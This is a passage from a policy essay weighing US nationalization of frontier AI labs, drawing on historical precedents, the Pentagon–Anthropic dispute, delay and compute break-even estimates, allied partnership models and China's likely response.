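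These rules would slow the research because people learn from one another's failures. General Groves wanted each Manhattan Project scientist to know only what his own job required. Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow open discussion inside Los Alamos, including a weekly meeting for the scientific staff, because the physicists couldn't solve their problems in separate groups. A government AI project could also combine tight security around the site with open discussion inside it, but a single spy on the staff could then learn almost everything.

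Security problems can also stop work. In July 2004, the director of Los Alamos halted almost all activity after staff reported two classified computer disks missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Low-risk work resumed within weeks, but some of the riskiest work did not restart until early 2005. Investigators concluded that the missing disks had never existed. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. The leaders of an AI project might feel obliged to do the same if they lost track of a copy of their best model.

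### New managers

The government could keep a lab's managers and give them new goals. This would cause the least disruption, but it would leave much of the control with the people whose power had worried the project's supporters. At General Motors, the government left daily operations to the company but still forced out the chief executive in March 2009 and replaced much of the board.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes much closer supervision. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models, and the project would have to make a case for safety before each new stage. Staff would report regularly on what the models could do, and either staff or leadership could order an emergency pause. She wants the delays these checks would cause because she thinks a careless project could be worse than none. But if the board met only once a month,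 tens of thousands of chips could sit idle until it decided, unless the project planned other work for them.

Merging several labs would take extra time because their software, chips and research habits differ. Google combined its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released Gemini, their first major joint model, less than eight months later. This suggests that labs can merge quickly, although these two already had the same owner and used the same kind of chips.

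### Three past conversions

The United States has converted large operations before, with mixed results.

| Conversion | Time to take control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–1920 | 2 days from the president's order | Less congestion, a loss of over $1 billion |
| Airport screening, 2001–2002 | 3 months from the law, 12 months for a federal workforce | Met its deadline, at a much higher cost than planned |
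| Nuclear weapons work, 1946–1947 | 5 months from the law | Weak output at first, better bombs by spring 1948 |

President Wilson announced the railroad takeover on 26 December 1917, when freight cars were jamming the eastern ports during the First World War. A 1916 law allowed him to take over transport in wartime, so he had the legal authority that Truman later lacked. The trains kept running because the same people operated them. In March 1918, Congress promised the owners a yearly payment based on their average operating income over three years. The government pooled equipment, raised wages and freight rates, and returned the lines in March 1920.

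The railroads are the best precedent for a quick handover, but they were easier to run than a frontier lab because they used established technology and had few competitors who could hire away their staff. The government compensated the railroads based on their past profits. Under that formula, OpenAI and Anthropic would receive nothing, since they have lost money on operations.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress replaced private airport screeners with federal employees. President Bush signed the law on 19 November 2001, and a year later the new Transportation Security Administration had federal screeners at more than 400 airports. The cost of one recruitment contract rose from $104 million to about $741 million. In 2005, government auditors found that screeners did no better in undercover tests than in an earlier round. Congress had also required screeners to be citizens, which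 excluded as many as 80% of those at San Francisco's airport. The agency could train replacements in a few weeks, but an AI lab would need years to train replacements for its best researchers.

In the third conversion, the government already owned everything and only moved the program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Truman signed the law on 1 August 1946, and the commission took over on 1 January 1947. The Senate did not confirm the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, until April. The new commissioners found parts for only a few bombs and no bomb ready for use, because many scientists had left and one of Hanford's three reactors was shut down. Much of this decline happened before the transfer, while Congress argued about who should control atomic energy. Uncertainty before a conversion may therefore do as much harm as the conversion itself.

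The Manhattan Project avoided this kind of conversion by hiring companies. The Army signed contracts with DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, whose managers and engineers remained company employees. DuPont started construction at Hanford in 1943 and had the first reactor running by September 1944. The Army did take land from thousands of people at Hanford and Oak Ridge, and some of them disputed the price in court while construction continued.

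### What the Pentagon got from coercing Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best recent evidence of what happens when the government tries to force a frontier lab to cooperate. It was about how the military could use a model, so it stopped far short of a takeover.

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept his terms, and it refused on 26 February. The Pentagon had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act. Instead, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses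 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic. Her order still let the Pentagon stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

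On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a model with Anthropic's restrictions might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court seems not to have ruled on the request by early December.

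Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reported. In its prospectus, the company also warns of "significant reputational harm" regardless of who wins in court and lists nationalization among its political risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It had good reason to emphasize the damage in court and to disclose every risk to investors. Any loss is hard to see in its results, since its revenue grew rapidly and its share sale set a record.

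The main downside for the Pentagon was losing a supplier. A little over three months after the removal order, it had moved most of its AI work to other models, Fortune reported. Anthropic still hadn't accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The government had little financial power over Anthropic, whose Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, only slightly more than the company took in each day in the third quarter. Government ownership would solve that problem by letting officials write the terms themselves. But they would still need the help of employees, who might share the objections of the managers the government had replaced.

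### More control without a takeover

Soft nationalization would let the government avoid the compensation bill and most of the resignations. Congress could require permanent on-site inspectors at frontier labs, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at every American nuclear power plant. It could also require licenses for very large training runs, set security standards, or give the government a say in the choice of directors. A small shareholding, like the 5% that Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) criticizes, would give the government income but little control.

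Such rules can reduce a company's value without requiring the government to compensate the owners. Courts treat a regulation as a taking only if it goes very far, and owners rarely win such cases. Foreign customers would probably also accept an inspected company more readily than a state laboratory.

However, soft nationalization would give the government less control. The government could stop a dangerous release or require better security, but it couldn't combine several labs' computers into one training run or decide what the researchers worked on. Companies could also withhold information, as Pfizer did in 2020, or go to court, as Anthropic did. Soft nationalization could provide much of the protection against theft and reckless releases that some supporters mainly want, but it would do little for those who want one large national project.

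The government has more options when a company is failing. In September 2008, less than six weeks after Congress passed a law allowing it, regulators took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance American home loans. They replaced both chief executives, and the Treasury took rights to 79.9% of the shares without paying shareholders market value. Both companies were close to insolvency, so their shareholders had little to claim. A bankrupt OpenAI would be much cheaper to take over than the OpenAI of late 2026.

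### How many months would a conversion cost?

No one has measured how much a takeover would slow a frontier lab, so any estimate depends on judgment. The estimate below counts the months of research lost, measured at the lab's normal pace. It starts on the day the government takes control, so it leaves out the time Congress needs to pass a law. It also excludes any gains from pooling computers.

In the low case, Congress has passed a law, the labs cooperate, and they keep using their current data centers. In the middle case, Congress has also passed a law, but some owners and employees resist, and part of the work moves to secure sites. In the high case, the president acts on doubtful authority, many leading researchers resign, and officials impose strict secrecy at once. Each entry in the table gives the share of normal output lost and how long the loss lasts.

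| Cause of delay | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal disputes and handover | 25% for 2 months | 50% for 3 months | 75% for 4 months |
| Resignations and waits for clearances | 10% for 5 months | 20% for 10 months | 40% for 15 months |
| Tighter security | 10% for 10 months | 20% for 15 months | 30% for 20 months |
| Loss or relocation of computers | none | 10% for 15 months | 25% for 12 months |
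| New management and mergers | 10% for 5 months | 20% for 5 months | 30% for 10 months |
| Total lost | about 2 months | about 7 months | about 13 months |

Past cases suggest rough limits for some of these figures. The steel seizure lasted about two months, a contractor's Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, and Abilene's first buildings took 15 months. The percentages are more speculative.

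All the delays start on the first day and overlap, so the totals come from multiplying what remains after each one. In the first three months of the middle case, for example, the lab would produce

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 23%

of its normal output. Adding up the losses month by month gives the total.

Security makes the biggest difference in the middle case. Without the tighter rules, the project would lose five months instead of seven, while preventing all the resignations and clearance delays would save only about one month. But many supporters want the project mainly for its security, so they may think that security is worth losing two months. The estimate also assumes that people eventually get used to the rules. If security permanently slowed research by 10%, the project would lose more than one additional month every year.

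The same method gives rough estimates for soft nationalization. If the government imposed only the security rules in the table, the labs would lose about one month in the low case, three in the middle case and six in the high case.

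## Would nationalization slow a democratic AI push or speed it up?

Nationalization could both slow a democratic AI push and speed it up. A merged project would start with far more compute than any single lab, even if the conversion delayed its research by months. After that, it would have to add computers and develop ideas as fast as the companies would have on their own. Whether it helped a democratic AI push would depend mainly on how soon the decisive advances came and how allies and China reacted.

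### The case for speed

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the West to bring its best scientists together and "use every GPU we can find" (the graphics chips that most labs train on). Frontier labs keep many of their methods secret, so they use compute to repeat experiments that competitors have already run. A merged project could run each experiment once. It could also pool the labs' chips, which Berg and Ho think would be worth about a year of progress even without new money. If Congress added money every year, the project could keep growing through a financial crisis that stopped private labs.

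Aschenbrenner also wants the government to start early, because he thinks it needs a couple of years to secure the data centers, brief senior officials and get a merged lab working. If it waited until AI was already doing most AI research, it would be reorganizing the labs just when progress was fastest. He expects AI to reach that stage in 2028 or 2029, so on his schedule the government would have to act almost immediately.

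### Protection against theft

A government project could be slower than the private labs and still leave the United States further ahead of China if it stopped China from stealing the results, because copying a finished model takes far less time and money than training one. *America's Superintelligence Project* concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a RAND scale of five security levels. The third level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while stopping a determined foreign state takes the fourth or fifth. In 2024, no company had reached even the third.

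A small calculation shows how likely theft would have to be to justify a takeover. Suppose American labs are 12 months ahead of China, and a successful theft would erase the whole lead. If q is the chance of such a theft, private labs can expect to keep a lead of

12 × (1 − q) months.

A conversion that cost seven months, the middle estimate in the previous section, would leave five. Even a project that nobody could rob would then do better than the private labs only if

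12 × (1 − q) < 5, or q > 58%.

By the same method, imposing strict security on labs that stay private would shorten the lead by about three months, to nine. If the rules stopped every theft, they would be worthwhile whenever q was above 25%. Nationalization would be better than the rules only if China still had at least a 44% chance of stealing from the regulated labs. Unless the rules worked badly, the risk of theft is therefore a stronger reason to impose government security on private labs than to nationalize them.

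Belfield expects the two highest security levels to hurt recruitment and slow research, so he thinks companies would adopt them only if the government required and helped all of them to do so. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, says the government could feasibly help several labs at once in this way. It also warns that one national project would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. A single project would keep out criminals and smaller states more reliably than China, which has the most resources and the strongest motive.

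A stolen model would not erase the whole lead, because China would still need chips to run it and the model would soon be out of date. Stolen research methods would stay useful for longer.

### The case for delay

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that an industry learns which ideas work through competition, as many companies try different things and most attempts fail. If the government owned the labs, officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. Thierer objects to government shareholdings for the same reason, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

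The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, supports his view. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released their own. A single national project might have discovered the method too, but its managers would not have lost customers by ignoring it.

Japan's Fifth Generation project shows the risk of backing one approach. Between 1982 and 1992, the Japanese government spent more than ¥50 billion on computers designed for logical inference, then a leading approach to AI. The machines worked, but cheaper general-purpose computers overtook them and few companies wanted them. An American project in 2027 would start with methods that already work, so it would face less of this risk at first. The risk would grow if progress came to depend on a new method that the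 project's managers disliked.

Decisions would probably also take longer. A private lab can cancel a disappointing training run and give the chips to another team the same day, while a public project might first have to explain the failure to a supervisory board and to Congress. Its priorities could also change after every election, and members of Congress would want data centers in their own states. The Pentagon could switch to other labs' models in its dispute with Anthropic, but a country with only one project would have no substitute.

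Supporters can reply that a government project could keep several teams competing. The Manhattan Project developed three ways to enrich uranium, as well as making plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. But internal competition is weaker than competition between companies, because the same managers set every team's budget and can end the contest at any time.

### A break-even model

How long could a larger starting pool make up for slower growth? A simple model compares the state project with the leading lab as it would have been without nationalization. Let m be the number by which pooling multiplies the largest project's compute, s the yearly growth factor under the state, and p the factor under companies. After t years, the state project has

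m × (s / p)^t

times as much compute as the lab. The advantage ends when this equals 1, which happens at

t = ln m / ln(p / s).

Berg and Ho's estimate for pooling suggests m = 4.5. Public and private clusters have grown about 1.8 and 2.7 times a year, so

t = ln 4.5 / ln 1.5 ≈ 3.7 years.

If the conversion stops all growth for a year, the state project has one year less to expand:

t = ln(4.5 / 1.8) / ln 1.5 ≈ 2.3 years after the takeover.

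The table gives the state project's compute as a multiple of the private lab's.

| Years after the takeover | No interruption | Growth stops for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

These rates are only illustrative. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year when no government was trying to build frontier AI, so a well-funded project's clusters might grow faster. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the number of years until the advantage ends.

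| Assumption | No interruption | Growth stops for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Pooling only doubles compute | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Pooling multiplies compute by 7 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| State compute grows 1.4 times a year | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| State compute grows 2.3 times a year | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Private compute grows 3.3 times a year | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Both grow 2.7 times a year | never ends | never ends |

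The state's growth rate matters most. If it rises from 1.8 to 2.3, the advantage lasts more than twice as long without an interruption, and almost twice as long with one.

But even growing 1.8 times a year would be expensive. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a pool 4.5 times as large would have had 7.7 million and needed another 6.1 million to grow that much in a year. Each would cost roughly $27,000, based on the price of the first Colossus's hardware after a year of 30% improvement in value for money. The total would be about $165 billion, a quarter more than an Apollo-sized budget, and would rise by almost 40% a year after that.

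Companies may not keep up their old pace either. With the same improvement in value for money, growing 2.7 times a year requires doubling spending every year. Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 implies an increase of only about 37%, which would raise the four companies' yearly purchases of compute about 1.8 times. If private growth slowed to that rate, the state project would keep its advantage as long as Congress kept paying. But the leading lab could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips.

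### What the model leaves out

Better research methods let a lab get more from each chip. Suppose such improvements triple what private labs get from their compute every year, while a less inventive state project manages 2.5 times. Even without an interruption, the project's advantage would then last

ln 4.5 / ln((2.7 × 3) / (1.8 × 2.5)) ≈ 2.6 years

instead of 3.7. The effect could also go the other way at first, because a merged project would know every lab's secrets.

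The model also assumes that one project can use all the pooled chips, including those that now serve customers. It leaves out the quality of the staff, but a project that doubled its compute and lost the people who knew how to use it might gain nothing.

The timing of the main advances could matter more than any of this. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. If they are right, a takeover in early 2027 would disrupt the labs in the most important months. If the main advances come in the early 2030s, a state project would probably have lost its head start by then because it would grow more slowly. The case for nationalization is strongest if the advances come roughly one to three years after the takeover, when the worst disruption is over and the project still has more compute than a private lab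 would have had.

### A partnership with companies and allies

Belfield thinks full nationalization is very unlikely because of its cost, the lawsuits it would cause and the government's lack of experience. He proposes a partnership between the United States, other democracies and the leading companies, like the F-35 fighter program. Lockheed Martin leads that program, and partner countries get access and contracts partly according to what they pay. In the AI version, the American government would arrange land, permits, power and security. Companies would build the data center, supply the methods and share the profits. The American government would make most decisions after consulting its allies, who could leave if they were unhappy.

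The partnership would begin with a pilot. Companies have usually already ordered the current generation of chips, so the partners would commit to buying the next one. They would build a single large cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it. If that went well, they would repeat this with a larger cluster every year or two. Later, chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively, and the remaining private labs would join. By that stage, the partnership would be close to a government-run project.

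Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks a national project first for security and private labs first for feasibility, where the allied project comes last. The rankings are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

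A partnership might also keep its advantage for longer than a takeover. Suppose it has only twice the leading lab's compute at the start, but the companies stay willing and it grows 2.3 times a year without an interruption. Its advantage would last

ln 2 / ln(2.7 / 2.3) ≈ 4.3 years,

against 3.7 years for an uninterrupted takeover and 2.3 for an interrupted one. The growth rate is again an assumption, and the F-35 shows how it could prove too high. Belfield himself calls the program notorious for delays and cost overruns. He also expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build, which would be far too slow if superintelligence is close.

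Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving allies more formal power. It borrows from Intelsat, the international organization set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and so decide most questions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the support of two-thirds of the founding members. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and any founding member could shut them all down. The project would hire one or more existing labs to train models, with runs perhaps 3 to 10 times as large as they could otherwise afford. The members would also agree to ban frontier training outside the project.

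These safeguards would make the project more attractive to allies, but some would slow it down. Belfield cites a small experiment in which training spread over several sites took about twice as long as training at one. In the proposal, which is presented as tentative, more bureaucracy is an acceptable tradeoff for limiting any one country's power.

### Would allies trust an American state project?

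The United States could not build frontier AI without its allies. It depends on Taiwan's chip factories, South Korea's memory, Japanese chemicals and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that these countries could slow an American project that excluded them and put their resources into their own project. He thinks the threat is weak, because America's East Asian allies depend on the United States for defense.

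The export controls of June 2026 showed allies that private ownership did not guarantee them access. The government has since lifted the controls but kept the power to reimpose them, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). American control of the models was also a concern at that summer's G7 summit (Li, *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, 2026) and NATO summit (Stanciuc, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, 2026). Reiners writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (2026) that the brief shutoff increased Europe's desire for its own AI.

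Some Europeans distrust the companies as well. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) objects to proposals for Europe to offer American cloud companies energy and easier permits in return for access to their models. Caffarra doesn't accept that Europe needs the latest American models enough to agree to almost any terms. Someone with her view would care little whether Anthropic or the American government owned the models.

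Most allies would probably trust a project run only by Washington less than they trust private labs. A company wants to keep its foreign customers, and it can lobby or sue when officials try to cut them off. A state laboratory would lack both that motive and the independence to resist. But a company cannot guarantee access that the government may later forbid, while a treaty could at least bind the government. A joint project that gave allies real voting rights might therefore earn more trust than either private labs or a project run by Washington alone.

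A treaty would not remove the risk entirely. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a partner in the F-35 program, for buying a Russian air defense system. Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion into the program. An American president could treat a partner in an AI project the same way, which is why Forethought wants foreign governments to be able to shut down the data centers.

Trust would also affect how much money allies gave. European pension funds and Norway's oil fund already own shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, which they can sell at any time. Allied parliaments would have to approve any spending on a state project and explain to voters what their country would get in return. Bosticco's *Why the United States Needs Europe* (2026) argues that Washington has to offer allies a stake in the technology, instead of exploiting their dependence, if it wants to outcompete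 China. Allies could also bargain as a group. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some real choice.

### How might China respond?

Forethought's 2024 note suggests that an American merger might prompt China to pool its own computers, and that China might be better at it. But all Chinese companies together had only about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, fewer than OpenAI alone. Even pooling all of them would have left China far behind a merged American project, unless China had many more chips abroad or in secret. Pooling would still help a Chinese project get much closer to where the largest American lab is now.

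A declared national project could also persuade Beijing to spend more. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect other countries to see such a project as an attempt to build a weapon. China might then join an arms race or threaten to sabotage the American data centers. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that American trade restrictions have failed to slow Chinese technology and may have accelerated it by making China more self-reliant, though the article acknowledges that nobody can know how China would have done without them.

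If China could not catch up, it might try to slow the United States down. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan. A blockade would hurt private labs as badly as a state project, but a state project might give China more reason to impose one. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* raises the possibility of a limited attack on the project, perhaps even with a small nuclear weapon. It argues that secrecy probably wouldn't help, because foreign governments can monitor electricity use and notice when well-known researchers disappear.

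An attack of this kind seems unlikely while both countries are unsure what AI will be able to do. It would be more plausible if Chinese leaders believed the United States was months away from being able to disarm them. Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten Chinese leaders less, because the United States would find it harder to plan a surprise attack with several governments and companies involved.

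### Is speed the right aim?

Barnett and Scher object to trying to win an AI race at all. They think researchers don't yet know how to control AI that is much smarter than people, so a faster project would leave less time to learn how. They favor building the means to halt frontier AI worldwide, and then using them. Their risk ratings can be used to compare a national project with the present system.

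| Risk | Private labs, light regulation | US national project | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High | Low |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | High | Low | Low |
| War | Medium | High | Low |
| Permanent dictatorship or other harmful lock-in | Medium | High | Medium |

In their view, nationalization would reduce misuse, make war and dictatorship more likely, and leave the risk of losing control high. They concede that a halt would be hard to achieve. A national project could make it somewhat easier, because the government would have fewer developers to stop.

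Other critics question whether there is a race to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the United States and China are racing yet, although many politicians and executives talk as if they were. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with the atomic bomb have misled American policymakers, and that the government needs more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

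Supporters of a lead reply that it gives a project time to pause. An American project that stops for three months to check a worrying result may lose its lead if China is two months behind, but if China is 18 months behind, the project can pause several times and stay ahead. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead. A single project could also decide to stop on its own, whereas competing labs would all have to agree. Forethought's 2026 proposal accepts earlier AGI in return for more control over when to stop.

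This argument works only if the people in charge are willing to stop. Forethought warned in an earlier note that a government that merged its labs to beat China might find a pause politically harder, even with a larger lead. Truthdig's critical account, *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), describes how the Trump administration can oppose any slowdown as a danger to national security. Private labs are under pressure from investors and competitors, but Dario Amodei, who leads one of them, called on the industry on 12 September 2026 to slow down, according to *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

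Governments can prepare without settling this dispute. In the newsletter *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarizes a RAND strategy that would keep America's options open. It includes investment in AI safety, better information about who has how much compute, technology for checking compliance with international agreements, and emergency plans. Barnett and Scher note that some measures, such as protecting models from theft and controlling chip exports, would help both a national project and a worldwide halt.
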